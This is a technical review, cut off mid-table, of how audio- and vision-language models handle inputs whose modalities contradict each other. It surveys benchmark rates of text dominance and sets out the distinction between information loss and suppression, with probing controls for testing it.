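# Whether neural networks discard or inhibit conflicting information: information loss and suppression in internal representations

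## Models that receive two contradictory inputs

Many language models now take audio, images or video as well as text. Each kind of input is called a modality, and a model that takes several is multimodal. The inputs usually agree or complement one another, as when a user uploads a recording and types a question about it. Sometimes they contradict one another, and the model still has to give one answer.

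*Beyond Text Following* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests five audio-language models on recordings paired with text that contradicts them. In one example, the recording contains 23 seconds of continuous alarm, the prompt includes the description "The sound is not constant," and the model is asked whether the sound is constant. A model that follows the description answers no, although the recording supports yes. Across the five models and four sets of conflicts, 80.3% of answers matched the text and 18.0% matched the audio. With inputs that did not contradict the audio, the same models answered correctly 97.9% of the time.

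A conflict input is an input like this one, whose parts support different answers to the same question. The dominant input is the part that the answer follows, here the description. The overruled evidence is the information in the other part, here the unbroken sound of the alarm.

That evidence may have been lost before the model computed its answer. Perhaps the component that turns sound into numbers never encoded that the alarm was continuous, or a later step dropped the fact. This is information loss. Alternatively, the fact may still have been present in the network's internal states, but the description determined the answer anyway. This is suppression, a term that covers several different mechanisms.

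The two explanations require different repairs. If the first stage did not pass on the information that the alarm was continuous, the repair is to build or train a better first stage, because adjusting later stages will not recover that information. If the information was passed on but went unused, improving the first stage adds more of what the model already had, and the repair is to change how the model resolves the conflict.

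### From a recording to an answer

Most of the models in these experiments share a layout that *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes for models that take sound and video. A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Sounds and images must also be converted into vectors. An encoder, usually a separately trained network, cuts a picture or a spectrogram (a chart of a sound's frequencies over time) into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A projector, another trained layer, turns the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can take as input. The language model then receives a single sequence of positions, some holding sound and others text.

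This sequence passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Qwen2-Audio, an open model that turns up in many of these studies. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already at the position:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

The residual stream is the running vector at each position. Here $h_i^{l}$ is its value at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what attention adds, and $f_i^{l}$ is what the feed-forward network adds.

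Attention works by scoring pairs of positions. Every layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel. In each head, position $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, and every position $j$ has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The score of $j$ for $i$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head's output at $i$ is the mix of value vectors with those weights. Since the weights add up to one, a head that puts more weight on the description has less left for everything else.

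The causal mask $M_{ij}$ is zero when $j$ is at or before $i$ and minus infinity when $j$ comes after $i$. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The order of the inputs therefore matters. If the recording comes first, positions in the description can attend to the recording, but not the other way around.

The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last position of the prompt, called the answer position, which has access to the whole prompt. A final matrix converts the vector at this position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a second softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A useful measure for a conflict input is the margin, which is the score of the answer that the overruled evidence supports minus the score of the answer that the dominant input supports. In the alarm example,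 the margin is the score of "yes" minus the score of "no". It is negative whenever the description decides the answer, and the closer it is to zero, the closer the model came to answering "yes".

### How often text overrides sound

Text dominance is a model's tendency to answer from text when audio or images contradict it, and its rate is the share of conflicting inputs on which the model does so. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term differently, to mean that text tokens receive more attention per token than image or audio tokens. A model can be text-dominant in one sense but not the other. In its last layers, the image model Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives text tokens about 33 times as much attention per token as image tokens, yet it answers from the image more often than from the text on one large set of conflicts, described below.

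The largest test with speech is ALME, a benchmark that Billa (2026) introduced in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*. It contains 57,602 conflicts between audio and text in eight languages. Billa took short clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech, and changed one number, adjective or time expression in each transcript, or added or removed a negation. For example, "three cats" might become "five cats". The model then answered a two-option question about the changed element, which showed whether it followed the audio or the transcript. The prompt warned that the transcript might be wrong and told the model to answer from what it heard, so a model that answered from the transcript also failed to follow an instruction.

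Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the altered text over the audio in 16.6% of conflicts, and GPT-4o did in 23.2%. The rates were much higher for two open models, Ultravox (48.8%) and Qwen2-Audio (63.2%). All four models are now old. To check whether the models struggle with contradictory sources in general, Billa ran a control without sound. The speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the clips, and the two commercial models received this transcript alongside the altered one, with the same warnings about reliability. Gemini followed the altered text in 1.6% of these cases and GPT-4o in 0.9%.

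The comparison is slightly flawed because the control leaves out 3,855 clips in which Whisper got the crucial word wrong, and these are probably among the harder ones to make out. This can't explain the gap, because even if Gemini had followed the text on every one of those clips, its rate of following the text on the remaining 53,747 would still be above 10%.

The rates also move a good deal with language and wording. Gemini followed the text in 8.1% of English conflicts and 31.8% of Chinese ones, while Qwen2-Audio showed the reverse pattern, with 69.2% in English and 56.2% in Chinese. Billa then varied the prompt for Gemini on the English and Japanese items, where the starting rate was 19.0%. An order to ignore the transcript completely brought it down to 7.9%, and a label calling the transcript deliberately corrupted brought it down to 3.8%. An instruction to transcribe the audio before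 answering raised it to 33.0%. (Fine-tuning shifted the rate too, in opposite directions depending on which part of the model Billa trained.)

The 3.8% may be weaker evidence that the model uses the audio than it appears. Each question has two options, one of which matches the transcript, so a model told that the transcript is corrupted could pick the other option without using the recording.

Written descriptions of sounds can have a stronger effect than altered transcripts. In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) paired recordings with false descriptions. They told the models in the prompt that the description might be inaccurate and that using it was optional. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on questions about everyday sounds fell from 87.5% without a description to 1.5% with a false one. Audio-Flamingo2's accuracy fell less, from 68.0% to 35.3%. In *Text Dominance in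 Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) tested qualities of the voice itself, using 3,594 items on emotion, speaker identity and sarcasm. For instance, a recording of a woman might be paired with text describing the speaker as male. Text dominance averaged 78% across their models.

The order of two contradictory inputs affects which one some models follow, but hardly matters in others. Cho, Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came last and about half the time when the audio came last, whereas Ultravox leaned towards the text in either order (*Who Wins the Conflict?*, 2026).

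### When the image prevails

Results vary much more when one of the inputs is an image. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 vision-language models on 2,000 items in which the image and the text conflict. The items were chosen to be easy to answer from either source, and every model scored above 95% when it had only the image or only the text. Most models followed the text when the two conflicted, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o-mini followed the image more often. Within each model family, larger models leaned further towards the image.

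Later studies found that the same model can follow the image in some conflicts and the text in others. *Grounding on Request* (Dassen, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on four sets of conflicts. One model, Qwen3.5-4B, followed the image on a set of controlled scenes and the text on a set of photographs whose captions named the wrong thing.

| Model | Conflicts | Followed image | Followed text | Source |
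|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Eight recognition tasks | 14.4% | 81.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Eight recognition tasks | 52.2% | 35.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | Eight recognition tasks | 52.0% | 33.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Controlled scenes (colour, shape, count, position) | 70% | 23% | Dassen and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Photographs with altered content | 16% | 84% | Dassen and colleagues |

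Averages hide some of this. GPT-4o-mini followed the image in 94.4% of conflicts about sports and 19.4% of conflicts about counting.

Image quality can also affect which input a model follows. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, blurred the images they gave to a Qwen3 vision-language model. When a sharp image and the text conflicted, the model followed the image in 47.25% of its answers and the text in 42.20%. Under the heaviest blur, it could still answer 65.10% of the questions correctly from the image alone, but it followed the image only 3.20% of the time when the text conflicted with it.

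Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an account of such shifts. They first measured how strongly a model favours each answer with no evidence, with only the text, and with only the image. From these they predicted its preference when both are present:

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's answer, $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence that text and image each supply on their own, $\pi_0$ is the model's preference when it has neither input, and $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the weights the model gives to each modality. The weights were fitted on cases where at most one input was degraded, and the formula was tested on cases where both were. The formula explained 80 to 86% of the variance in three of the four models and 69% in the fourth.

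If this is right, a high rate of text answers does not necessarily mean that a model gives text more weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the weight is 0.8 for text and 1 for images. A passage that supplies 5 units of evidence then counts for 4, which still outweighs an image that supplies 3. Written passages often state the answer outright, so they may be the stronger evidence in many of these tests.

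Models that take text, images and sound together mostly favour the image when the three conflict. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave ten of these models 1,000 inputs in which the text, image and sound each pointed to a different answer. Eight favoured the image, including Gemini 3 Flash in 82% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 72%. The other two, Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni, favoured the text in 52% of cases. All ten followed the sound in less than 21% of cases. The two models that favoured text switched to favouring the image when the sound was removed, so a third input can change which of the other two a model favours.

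These figures should be read with caution because the question asked which option best describes what the example "is mainly about", which has no correct answer when the parts disagree. *Tri-PvP* (2026) also criticizes earlier three-way benchmarks for mixing direct sensory evidence with stated claims. The set that Yan and colleagues used appears open to this objection, since its text was always a statement such as "the bird is squawking". A model that gives more weight to direct evidence than to stated claims would appear to favor images.

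Models favor visual input over sound even when there is no competing text. Selvakumar and colleagues describe a scene in which a blue car and a woman walking a dog are visible but silent, while an ambulance siren sounds off screen.

Models asked to describe what they see and hear often report an engine and a barking dog but leave out a siren. Qwen2.5-Omni's captions captured 60% of the audio content of ordinary videos, but 23% after Selvakumar and colleagues swapped the videos' soundtracks.

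Models vary in how strongly they favor visual input over sound. On one set of sound-image conflicts in *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), a model without the study's conflict training mildly favored the image, following it 56.6% of the time and the audio 42.8%. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) reports that extra video frames hurt answers to questions about sound, while added sound did no similar damage to answers about video. In contrast, models tested on *C³PO* (2026), a benchmark that combines video, audio, images and text, often relied on text or audio that contradicted the video.

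### Why the answers alone cannot settle the matter

Researchers cannot distinguish loss from suppression by looking only at a model's behaviour. As Gao and colleagues point out, a model that never extracted the relevant sound gives the same output as one that extracted it and then followed the text.

Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 97.2% of ALME's questions correctly from the recording alone, so its early stages must pass on most of the information those questions require. But that result comes from a separate run with a different prompt, so it doesn't show what happens when the transcript is also present. In that case, the information from the recording might never reach the answer position, or it might reach it but have too little influence on the answer.

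Answers that follow the text are harder to interpret when a model performs poorly on the recording alone. Qwen2-Audio named the right emotion in 41.8% of Wang and colleagues' speech clips when it had no description, and in none when it had a false one. On more than half of the clips, the model had no correct answer for the text to override, so the fall to zero does not establish total suppression. Banerjee and colleagues check for this problem before they look inside a model. They excluded Baichuan-Omni-1.5 from the emotion category because it scored 9.9% from sound alone, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Even a score at chance does not prove that the model lost the information, because it may register the tone of a voice and still fail to answer in the form that the test requires.

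## What counts as loss and what counts as suppression

Information theory offers a strict definition of loss. Let $A$ be the answer that the recording supports and $R$ the internal states under examination. The mutual information between them is

$$I(A;R) = H(A) - H(A \mid R)$$

The entropy $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about $A$ before anyone looks at the states, and $H(A \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of the recordings contain a continuous alarm and half an interrupted one, $H(A)$ is one bit. $I(A;R)$ is then one bit if the alarm can always be identified from the states, and zero if the states are identical for both alarms. In this strict sense, a network has lost the evidence once $I(A;R)$ reaches zero.

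The data processing inequality makes such a loss permanent. For any function $f$,

$$I(A;f(R)) \le I(A;R)$$

so further computation can preserve or reduce what the states reveal about $A$, but never add to it. If the projector outputs the same vectors for both alarms, no later layer can tell them apart. The inequality only helps if $R$ includes everything that the later computation draws on. A single position does not meet that condition: the answer position may carry nothing about the alarm at layer 10 and a full bit at layer 15, because attention can copy the fact across from the recording's positions in between.

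### Why strict loss is rare

By this standard, language models lose almost nothing. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, the map from a text prompt to the final state at its last position is injective, meaning that no two different prompts produce the same state. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, real-analytic components (a strong form of smoothness), random starting weights from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

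The proof treats the squared distance between the final states of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve has no area. It can't be zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that separate the two final states by making the last position attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same final state. Training keeps that probability at zero, because a gradient step may stretch or bend a region of possible weights but does not flatten it into a set with no volume.

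Nikolaou and colleagues also searched trained models for collisions, where two different prompts produce the same state, and found none among about 5 billion pairs of prompts. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.620 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. Their algorithm SIPIT rebuilds a prompt from one layer's hidden states at every position, trying candidate tokens one position at a time. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error. The last state alone also identifies the prompt in principle, but they leave finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work. They conclude that when a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from internal states) fails, missing information is not the reason.

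This makes strict loss a poor tool for studying conflicts. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the theorem extends from hidden states to output probabilities. Suppose a model receives a written log of the alarm next to the false description and always answers "no". Its output probabilities would still differ, perhaps only slightly, depending on whether the log recorded a continuous or an interrupted alarm. In the strict sense, the model has lost nothing even in its output, although its answer never depends on the log.

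*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg et al., 2018) dealt with the same problem in smaller networks. Earlier researchers had reported that the mutual information between a network's input and its hidden layers falls during training. Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that it cannot fall in the networks those researchers studied. A network without randomness can store its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its states, so the mutual information is constant for discrete inputs and infinite for continuous ones. The earlier researchers had sorted the states into coarse bins, and their falling estimates tracked clustering, as the states for inputs of the same class moved closer together. Goldfeld and colleagues added a little noise to every hidden neuron, so that differences much finer than the noise no longer counted and mutual information became meaningful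 again.

Real hardware also rounds numbers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding the states to 8 bits, but it found a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. As prompts got longer, the pairs that were hardest to separate also moved closer together relative to the number of tokens in which they differed. Strict loss therefore does happen inside a language model, but the known cases required coarse rounding.

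None of this shows what happens to a recording before it reaches the language model. Nikolaou and colleagues name multimodal models as an open problem. *QuoVLA* (2026) argues that the result carries over to vision-language models, provided that the step that turns images and text into tokens is injective. That condition is in doubt for the alarm. An encoder that produces the same vectors for both alarms violates it, and the theorem then doesn't apply to the difference between them.

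### Naming a reader, a position and a layer

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a language model's states carry as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, provided different sentences always produce different states. Under that condition, asking whether the information is present is nearly pointless, and researchers need to define how easy it is to extract.

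Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one. They restrict the reader to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed prediction rules, for example all linear classifiers, and define

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](A)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to A) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid R)$$

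The first line is the average penalty for predicting $A$ from $R$ with the best rule in the family. The penalty is larger when the rule gives the true answer less probability. The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the rule is given no states. Usable information is how much access to the states can lower the penalty. The family must include the option of ignoring $R$ so that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

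A state can carry information that a linear reader can't recover. Suppose a state has two independent coordinates, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the alarm is continuous exactly when they have the same sign. The mutual information between the state and the alarm type is one bit, and a reader that multiplies the coordinates gets all of it. A linear reader gets none, because no weighted sum of the coordinates is correlated with the alarm type.

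Usable information can also grow as the network computes, which Xu and colleagues illustrate with encryption. With unlimited computing power, anyone who knows the public key could decode a message, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about. A reader with ordinary computing power learns almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decrypting it creates usable information. The data processing inequality therefore fails for usable information. A linear reader may fail to extract evidence at layer 5 but succeed at layer 20, so a low score at one layer does not prove a loss at the next.

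*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) argues that a probe should have the same structure as the part of the model that would use the information. The paper estimates that an English sentence carries about 31.2 bits about its own syntax tree. A probe built like an attention head could extract up to 28.0 of those bits from the states of BERT, an older language model. Yet none of BERT's own heads produced attention weights that closely resembled syntax trees. The probe's result shows that an attention head could extract most of this information, but doesn't establish that any head in BERT did.

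When a recording and its description conflict on a yes-or-no question, the recording's answer is always the opposite of the description's. A probe could therefore predict the recording's answer perfectly by reversing the description's, even in a model that received no sound. To rule this out, the description has to stay fixed while the recording varies. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) develops a suitable version of usable information, which counts only what the states add to a baseline. The paper's baseline was the identity of each word, and for a conflict it would be the description.

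The overruled evidence is lost at a given layer and set of positions, for a given reader, if the reader cannot identify the recording's answer any better with the model's states there than with the description alone. It is suppressed if the reader can do better with those states but the model still answers from the description. The classification may change with a different reader, layer or set of positions.

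### Six things that can happen to the evidence

Between the microphone and the answer, the fact that the alarm is continuous can fail to count in at least six ways.

| Case | What happens to the fact that the alarm is continuous | Loss or suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Never encoded | The encoder and projector do not deliver it to the language model | Loss throughout the language model |
| Overwritten | The language model has it at some position, then replaces it with content from the text | Loss at that position, from that layer on |
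| Not passed on | It stays at the recording's own positions and does not reach the answer position | Loss at the answer position, suppression in the model as a whole |
| Unreadable | It reaches later layers in a form that a probe can use and they cannot | Suppression if the reader is a probe, loss if the reader is the model |
| Outweighed | It pushes the answer towards "yes", and the text pushes harder towards "no" | Suppression |
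| Counteracted | The text reduces how hard it pushes towards "yes" | Suppression |

The causal mask prevents a description that follows the recording from overwriting the fact at the recording's own positions, but the description can overwrite it at later ones. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) covers the case where the fact is unreadable, and treats a language model trained mostly on text as a decoder built for a different signal.

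Outweighing and counteraction are easy to confuse because, with two possible answers, raising the score of "no" and lowering the score of "yes" have the same effect on the margin. A component that lowers the score of "yes" by a fixed amount, whatever the recording contains, therefore counts as outweighing, even if it looks like inhibition. Counteraction requires an interaction, meaning that the recording makes less difference when the text is present than when it is absent. Attention can produce this interaction because each head's weights add up to one, so more weight on the text leaves less for the recording.

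### A worked example

Let $a = +1$ if the recording supports "yes" and $-1$ if it supports "no". Let $t = -1$ if the description supports "no", and $t = 0$ if there is no description. The model answers "yes" when the margin $m$ is positive. In the conflict, $a = +1$ and $t = -1$, and four of the cases might look like this:

- Outweighed: $m = a + 3t = -2$. The recording keeps its full weight of 1.
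- Counteracted: $m = 0.1a + 2t = -1.9$. The text cuts the recording's weight to 0.1, and the weight returns to 1 if the text is absent.
- Overwritten: $m = 2t = -2$. The text has replaced $a$, and deleting the text at the input restores it.
- Unreadable: $m = 2t = -2$. The model cannot use $a$ with or without the text.

All four models answer "no", by almost the same margin. A researcher could then replace the recording with one that supports "no", or keep the original recording and delete the text.

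| Case | Conflict | Recording flipped ($a = -1$) | Text deleted at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighed | −2 | −4 | +1 |
| Counteracted | −1.9 | −2.1 | +1 |
| Overwritten | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Unreadable | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Deleting the text gives the right answer in the first three cases, so a correct answer after deletion does not distinguish among them. It only rules out the unreadable case, in which the model favors no answer after deletion.

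Flipping the recording is more informative, even though the answer stays "no" every time. The margin moves by 2 if the text outweighs the recording, by 0.2 if the text counteracts it, and not at all if the text has overwritten it. Without the text, the same flip would move the margin by 2 in all three cases. Dividing the effect with the text by the effect without it gives 1, 0.1 and 0, which measures how much of the recording's influence survives the conflict. The image weight $\beta_V$ in the formula of Barua and colleagues is a similar quantity. A value far below 1 would suggest counteraction, and a value near 1 would suggest outweighing.

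The margins also depend on where the researcher deletes the text's contribution. If the researcher deleted it only at the last layer, after any interaction, the margins would be +1 for outweighing, +0.1 for counteraction and 0 for overwriting.

The other two cases don't have their own rows. A fact that the encoder never captured gives the same numbers as an unreadable one. A fact that the model doesn't pass on matches the overwritten row if the text blocks it, and the unreadable row if the model would not have passed it on even without the text. Telling apart the cases that share a row requires measurements inside the network, with probes and patches.

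Most transformers rescale each vector to a standard size before the next component processes it, so a large contribution from the text shrinks everything else in the vector, including whatever came from the recording. Text that contributes heavily may therefore partly counteract sound, even if no component specialises in inhibiting sound.

### What researchers call suppression

Cho and colleagues make the strongest claim of suppression, writing that text "actively suppresses intact audio representations". They identified the components that mattered most for text and replaced their outputs at the text positions with averages. When the text and the recording conflicted over an adjective, this raised the share of Qwen2-Audio's answers that followed the recording from 0.33 to 0.82. That is good evidence that the text caused many of the wrong answers. But replacing these outputs is a form of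 text deletion, and it would give the same result whether the text had outweighed the recording or counteracted it.

A second ablation, this time of the components that mattered for audio, lowered the share from 0.33 to 0.13, and Cho and colleagues infer that the audio still contributes under conflict before the text overwhelms it. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the share can fall only through conflicts in which the model had been following the audio. The drop therefore does not show that the audio still had any influence in the conflicts where the model did not follow it.

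Banerjee and colleagues use "suppression" more broadly, for evidence that a probe can read at the language model's input but that the model then ignores. In Qwen2-Audio, their probe identified the speaker's gender with perfect accuracy from layer 13 of the encoder onwards, and the projector preserved this information. This rules out the never-encoded case for gender. They also screened for accuracy from sound alone, which makes the unreadable case unlikely. The other four cases remain open, and their term covers all four.

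Work on images uses different terms. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) describes a textual "override" in the late layers, which could mean overwriting, outweighing or counteraction. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) instead describes promotion by attention heads. Some heads raise the image's answer, some raise the caption's answer, and "router" heads raise whichever one the prompt asks for. If promotion were all that happened, the losing answer would only be outweighed.

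*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) provides evidence closer to counteraction. It studies conflicts between an image and general knowledge, and distinguishes promoting heads from suppressing ones. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the share of attention that the important heads gave to image tokens was 0.19 to 0.24 lower when the answer came from prior knowledge than when it came from the image. In PaliGemma, the share hardly changed, and the heads worked through changes in the content they attended to. Shifting attention away from the losing input is therefore one way to resolve a conflict, but at least one model resolves conflicts without it.

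Gao and colleagues come closest to the distinction drawn here. They ask whether audio evidence never becomes available at the answer position, or becomes available and is then "suppressed or overwritten during readout". The second option combines two of the six cases. Their first test is the deletion in the table's last column: they keep the recording, remove only the contradictory text, and compare the margins. In 64.1% of conflicts, the margin for the recording's answer was positive without the text and negative with it. The model could evidently use the recording in those conflicts, but the change in sign alone cannot show whether the text outweighed, counteracted or overwrote it. In conflicts over emotion in speech, the models gave the recording's answer only 48.9% of the time even without the text, so a larger share of those errors may come from loss or from evidence that the model cannot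 read.

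## Probing for the overruled evidence

A researcher can probe for overruled evidence by recording a model's internal states on many inputs, training a small classifier to predict a property of the input from those states, and testing the classifier on new inputs. The model does not change. In the alarm example, the property is whether the recording supports "yes" or "no", and the states come from runs in which the prompt also contains the false description.

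### The procedure

Researchers first choose a layer and a position. Many choose the answer position and train a separate probe for every layer, which shows how the score changes with depth.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, trained probes to read how many objects an image shows, and later applied them to images that contradict general knowledge, such as an ostrich with three legs. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ordinary images of one to nine objects and kept the 19,753 that the model counted correctly, so the model had evidently extracted most of these counts. For each of the 36 layers, they trained a classifier to estimate the probability of each count from the state at the answer position. They used 70% of the examples for training, 15% for calibration and for deciding when to stop, and 15% for testing. They kept copies of the same image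 in the same part so that a probe could not score well by recognising an image from its training data.

The baseline for the test score is about 23%, which a probe would get by always answering "one", because 4,505 of the 19,753 images showed a single object. Guessing at random among the nine possible counts would score only 11%.

Splitting the data by image does not always stop a probe from memorising answers. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders and VLMs* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) probes image encoders for the typical colour of an object, using 708 kinds of object and ten colours. It trains probes on some kinds of object and tests them on others, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising that bananas are yellow. A conflict dataset that reuses clips or descriptions needs a similar split.

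### Choosing a reader

A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the state's coordinates for each possible answer. A nonlinear probe adds one or more hidden layers, so it can also read facts that depend on nonlinear combinations of coordinates. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) uses both kinds to detect which of a model's sources disagree. It treats a linear probe's success as a sign that the conflict corresponds to directions in the states. This matters because the paper's repairs add vectors to the states.

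A more powerful probe is more likely to learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

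| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and 21.6 on the meaningless task. Its high tagging score is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

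Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is too unlike the real one. In the real task "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task its random tag never changes, so memorising one tag per word is the best strategy only in the control task. Low selectivity also doesn't show that the property is absent, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats such a result as inconclusive.

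Control labels are most useful when they preserve any shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a state from a chain of reasoning into another run would recover the correct answer. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising position alone. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept position as informative as before but removed any other link between the states and their labels. Probes trained on the real labels still scored higher than those trained on the shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

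The logit lens avoids this problem because it has nothing to train. It applies the model's own output weights to a state from a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$z^{l} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{l})$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the state at the answer position after layer $l$, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is its output matrix. These scores give a provisional margin at every layer.

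The lens detects evidence only in the form that the last layer uses, and a middle layer may store it differently. To check how much this matters, Gao and colleagues copied the answer-position state from a run without the false text into the conflict run and measured how the scores of the possible answers shifted. The logit lens predicted the ranking of these shifts with an average correlation of 0.67 across twelve combinations of model and task. The difference between the two runs' final scores, which can be calculated without looking inside the model, predicted the ranking with a correlation of 0.93. On a task about vocal sounds such as coughs and sighs, the lens's correlation was 0.92 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.24 for Voxtral-Small. So a lens reading that favours the recording is informative, but one that favours the text may only mean that the lens does not suit that model or layer.

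### Controls on the model and the input

Another control runs the same probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe read parts of speech from it with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. A random network preserves much of its input, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. An untrained language model behind a trained audio encoder would probably preserve much of the information about the sound too. A high score in that test would show that the evidence can be present without the language model having learned anything about sound, but not that the evidence is missing from the trained model.

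Removing the evidence from the input is more useful for studying conflicts. The researcher replaces the recording with silence, keeps the description and the original label, and trains a new probe. The probe's score measures how well the recording's answer can be predicted from the description alone, which is the baseline needed to apply the definition of loss.

Chen and colleagues did something similar when they converted their images to greyscale and evened out the brightness. For one mid-sized encoder, DINOv2-B, the best layer's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 43.8%, still far above the 14.0% from always guessing the most common colour. With the colour removed, the probe must have relied on other information, mostly the kind of object. A probe for the alarm could likewise output "continuous" because the states represent a smoke detector, and smoke detectors usually sound continuously.

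A third control trains the probe on runs without the contradictory text and tests it on runs that include it. This probe cannot have learned to reverse the text's answer, because its training runs contained no such text. But in a run without conflict, the recording's answer is usually also the answer the model is about to give. If the probe learns to read the upcoming answer, it will output the text's answer in a conflict. Failure on this test therefore doesn't establish that the information from the recording is lost. Gao and colleagues found that in Qwen2-Audio's late layers, a probe trained this way failed where one trained on conflict runs succeeded.

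### The problem with two-way conflicts

If a dataset contains only yes-or-no questions and the recording and description conflict on every item, a probe can predict the recording's answer with 100% accuracy by reversing the description's answer, even if the model can't process audio.

Random control labels do not detect this, because the probe is not memorising anything. Shuffling labels among items that share a description does not help either, since those items all have the same label.

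Adding items in which the two inputs agree solves this problem. If the inputs agree in half of the items, then half of the descriptions that support "no" accompany a recording that supports "yes", and the other half accompany one that supports "no". A probe that reads only the text now scores 50%, however it uses the text, so accuracy reliably above 50% has to come from the recording.

More answer options also reduce the problem. Suppose there are $K$ equally common answers, every item is a conflict, and the dataset's designers draw the false answer at random from the other $K-1$. The text then rules out one answer and says nothing about the rest, so the best text-only probe scores $1/(K-1)$. If only a share $c$ of the items are conflicts, a text-only probe can either repeat the text's answer or name one of the others, and its best score is

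$$\max\left(1-c,\ \frac{c}{K-1}\right)$$

This is lowest when $c=(K-1)/K$, where it equals chance.

| Answer options | Chance | Text-only probe, all items conflict | Text-only probe, half conflict | Share of conflicts that makes the text uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 1/2 |
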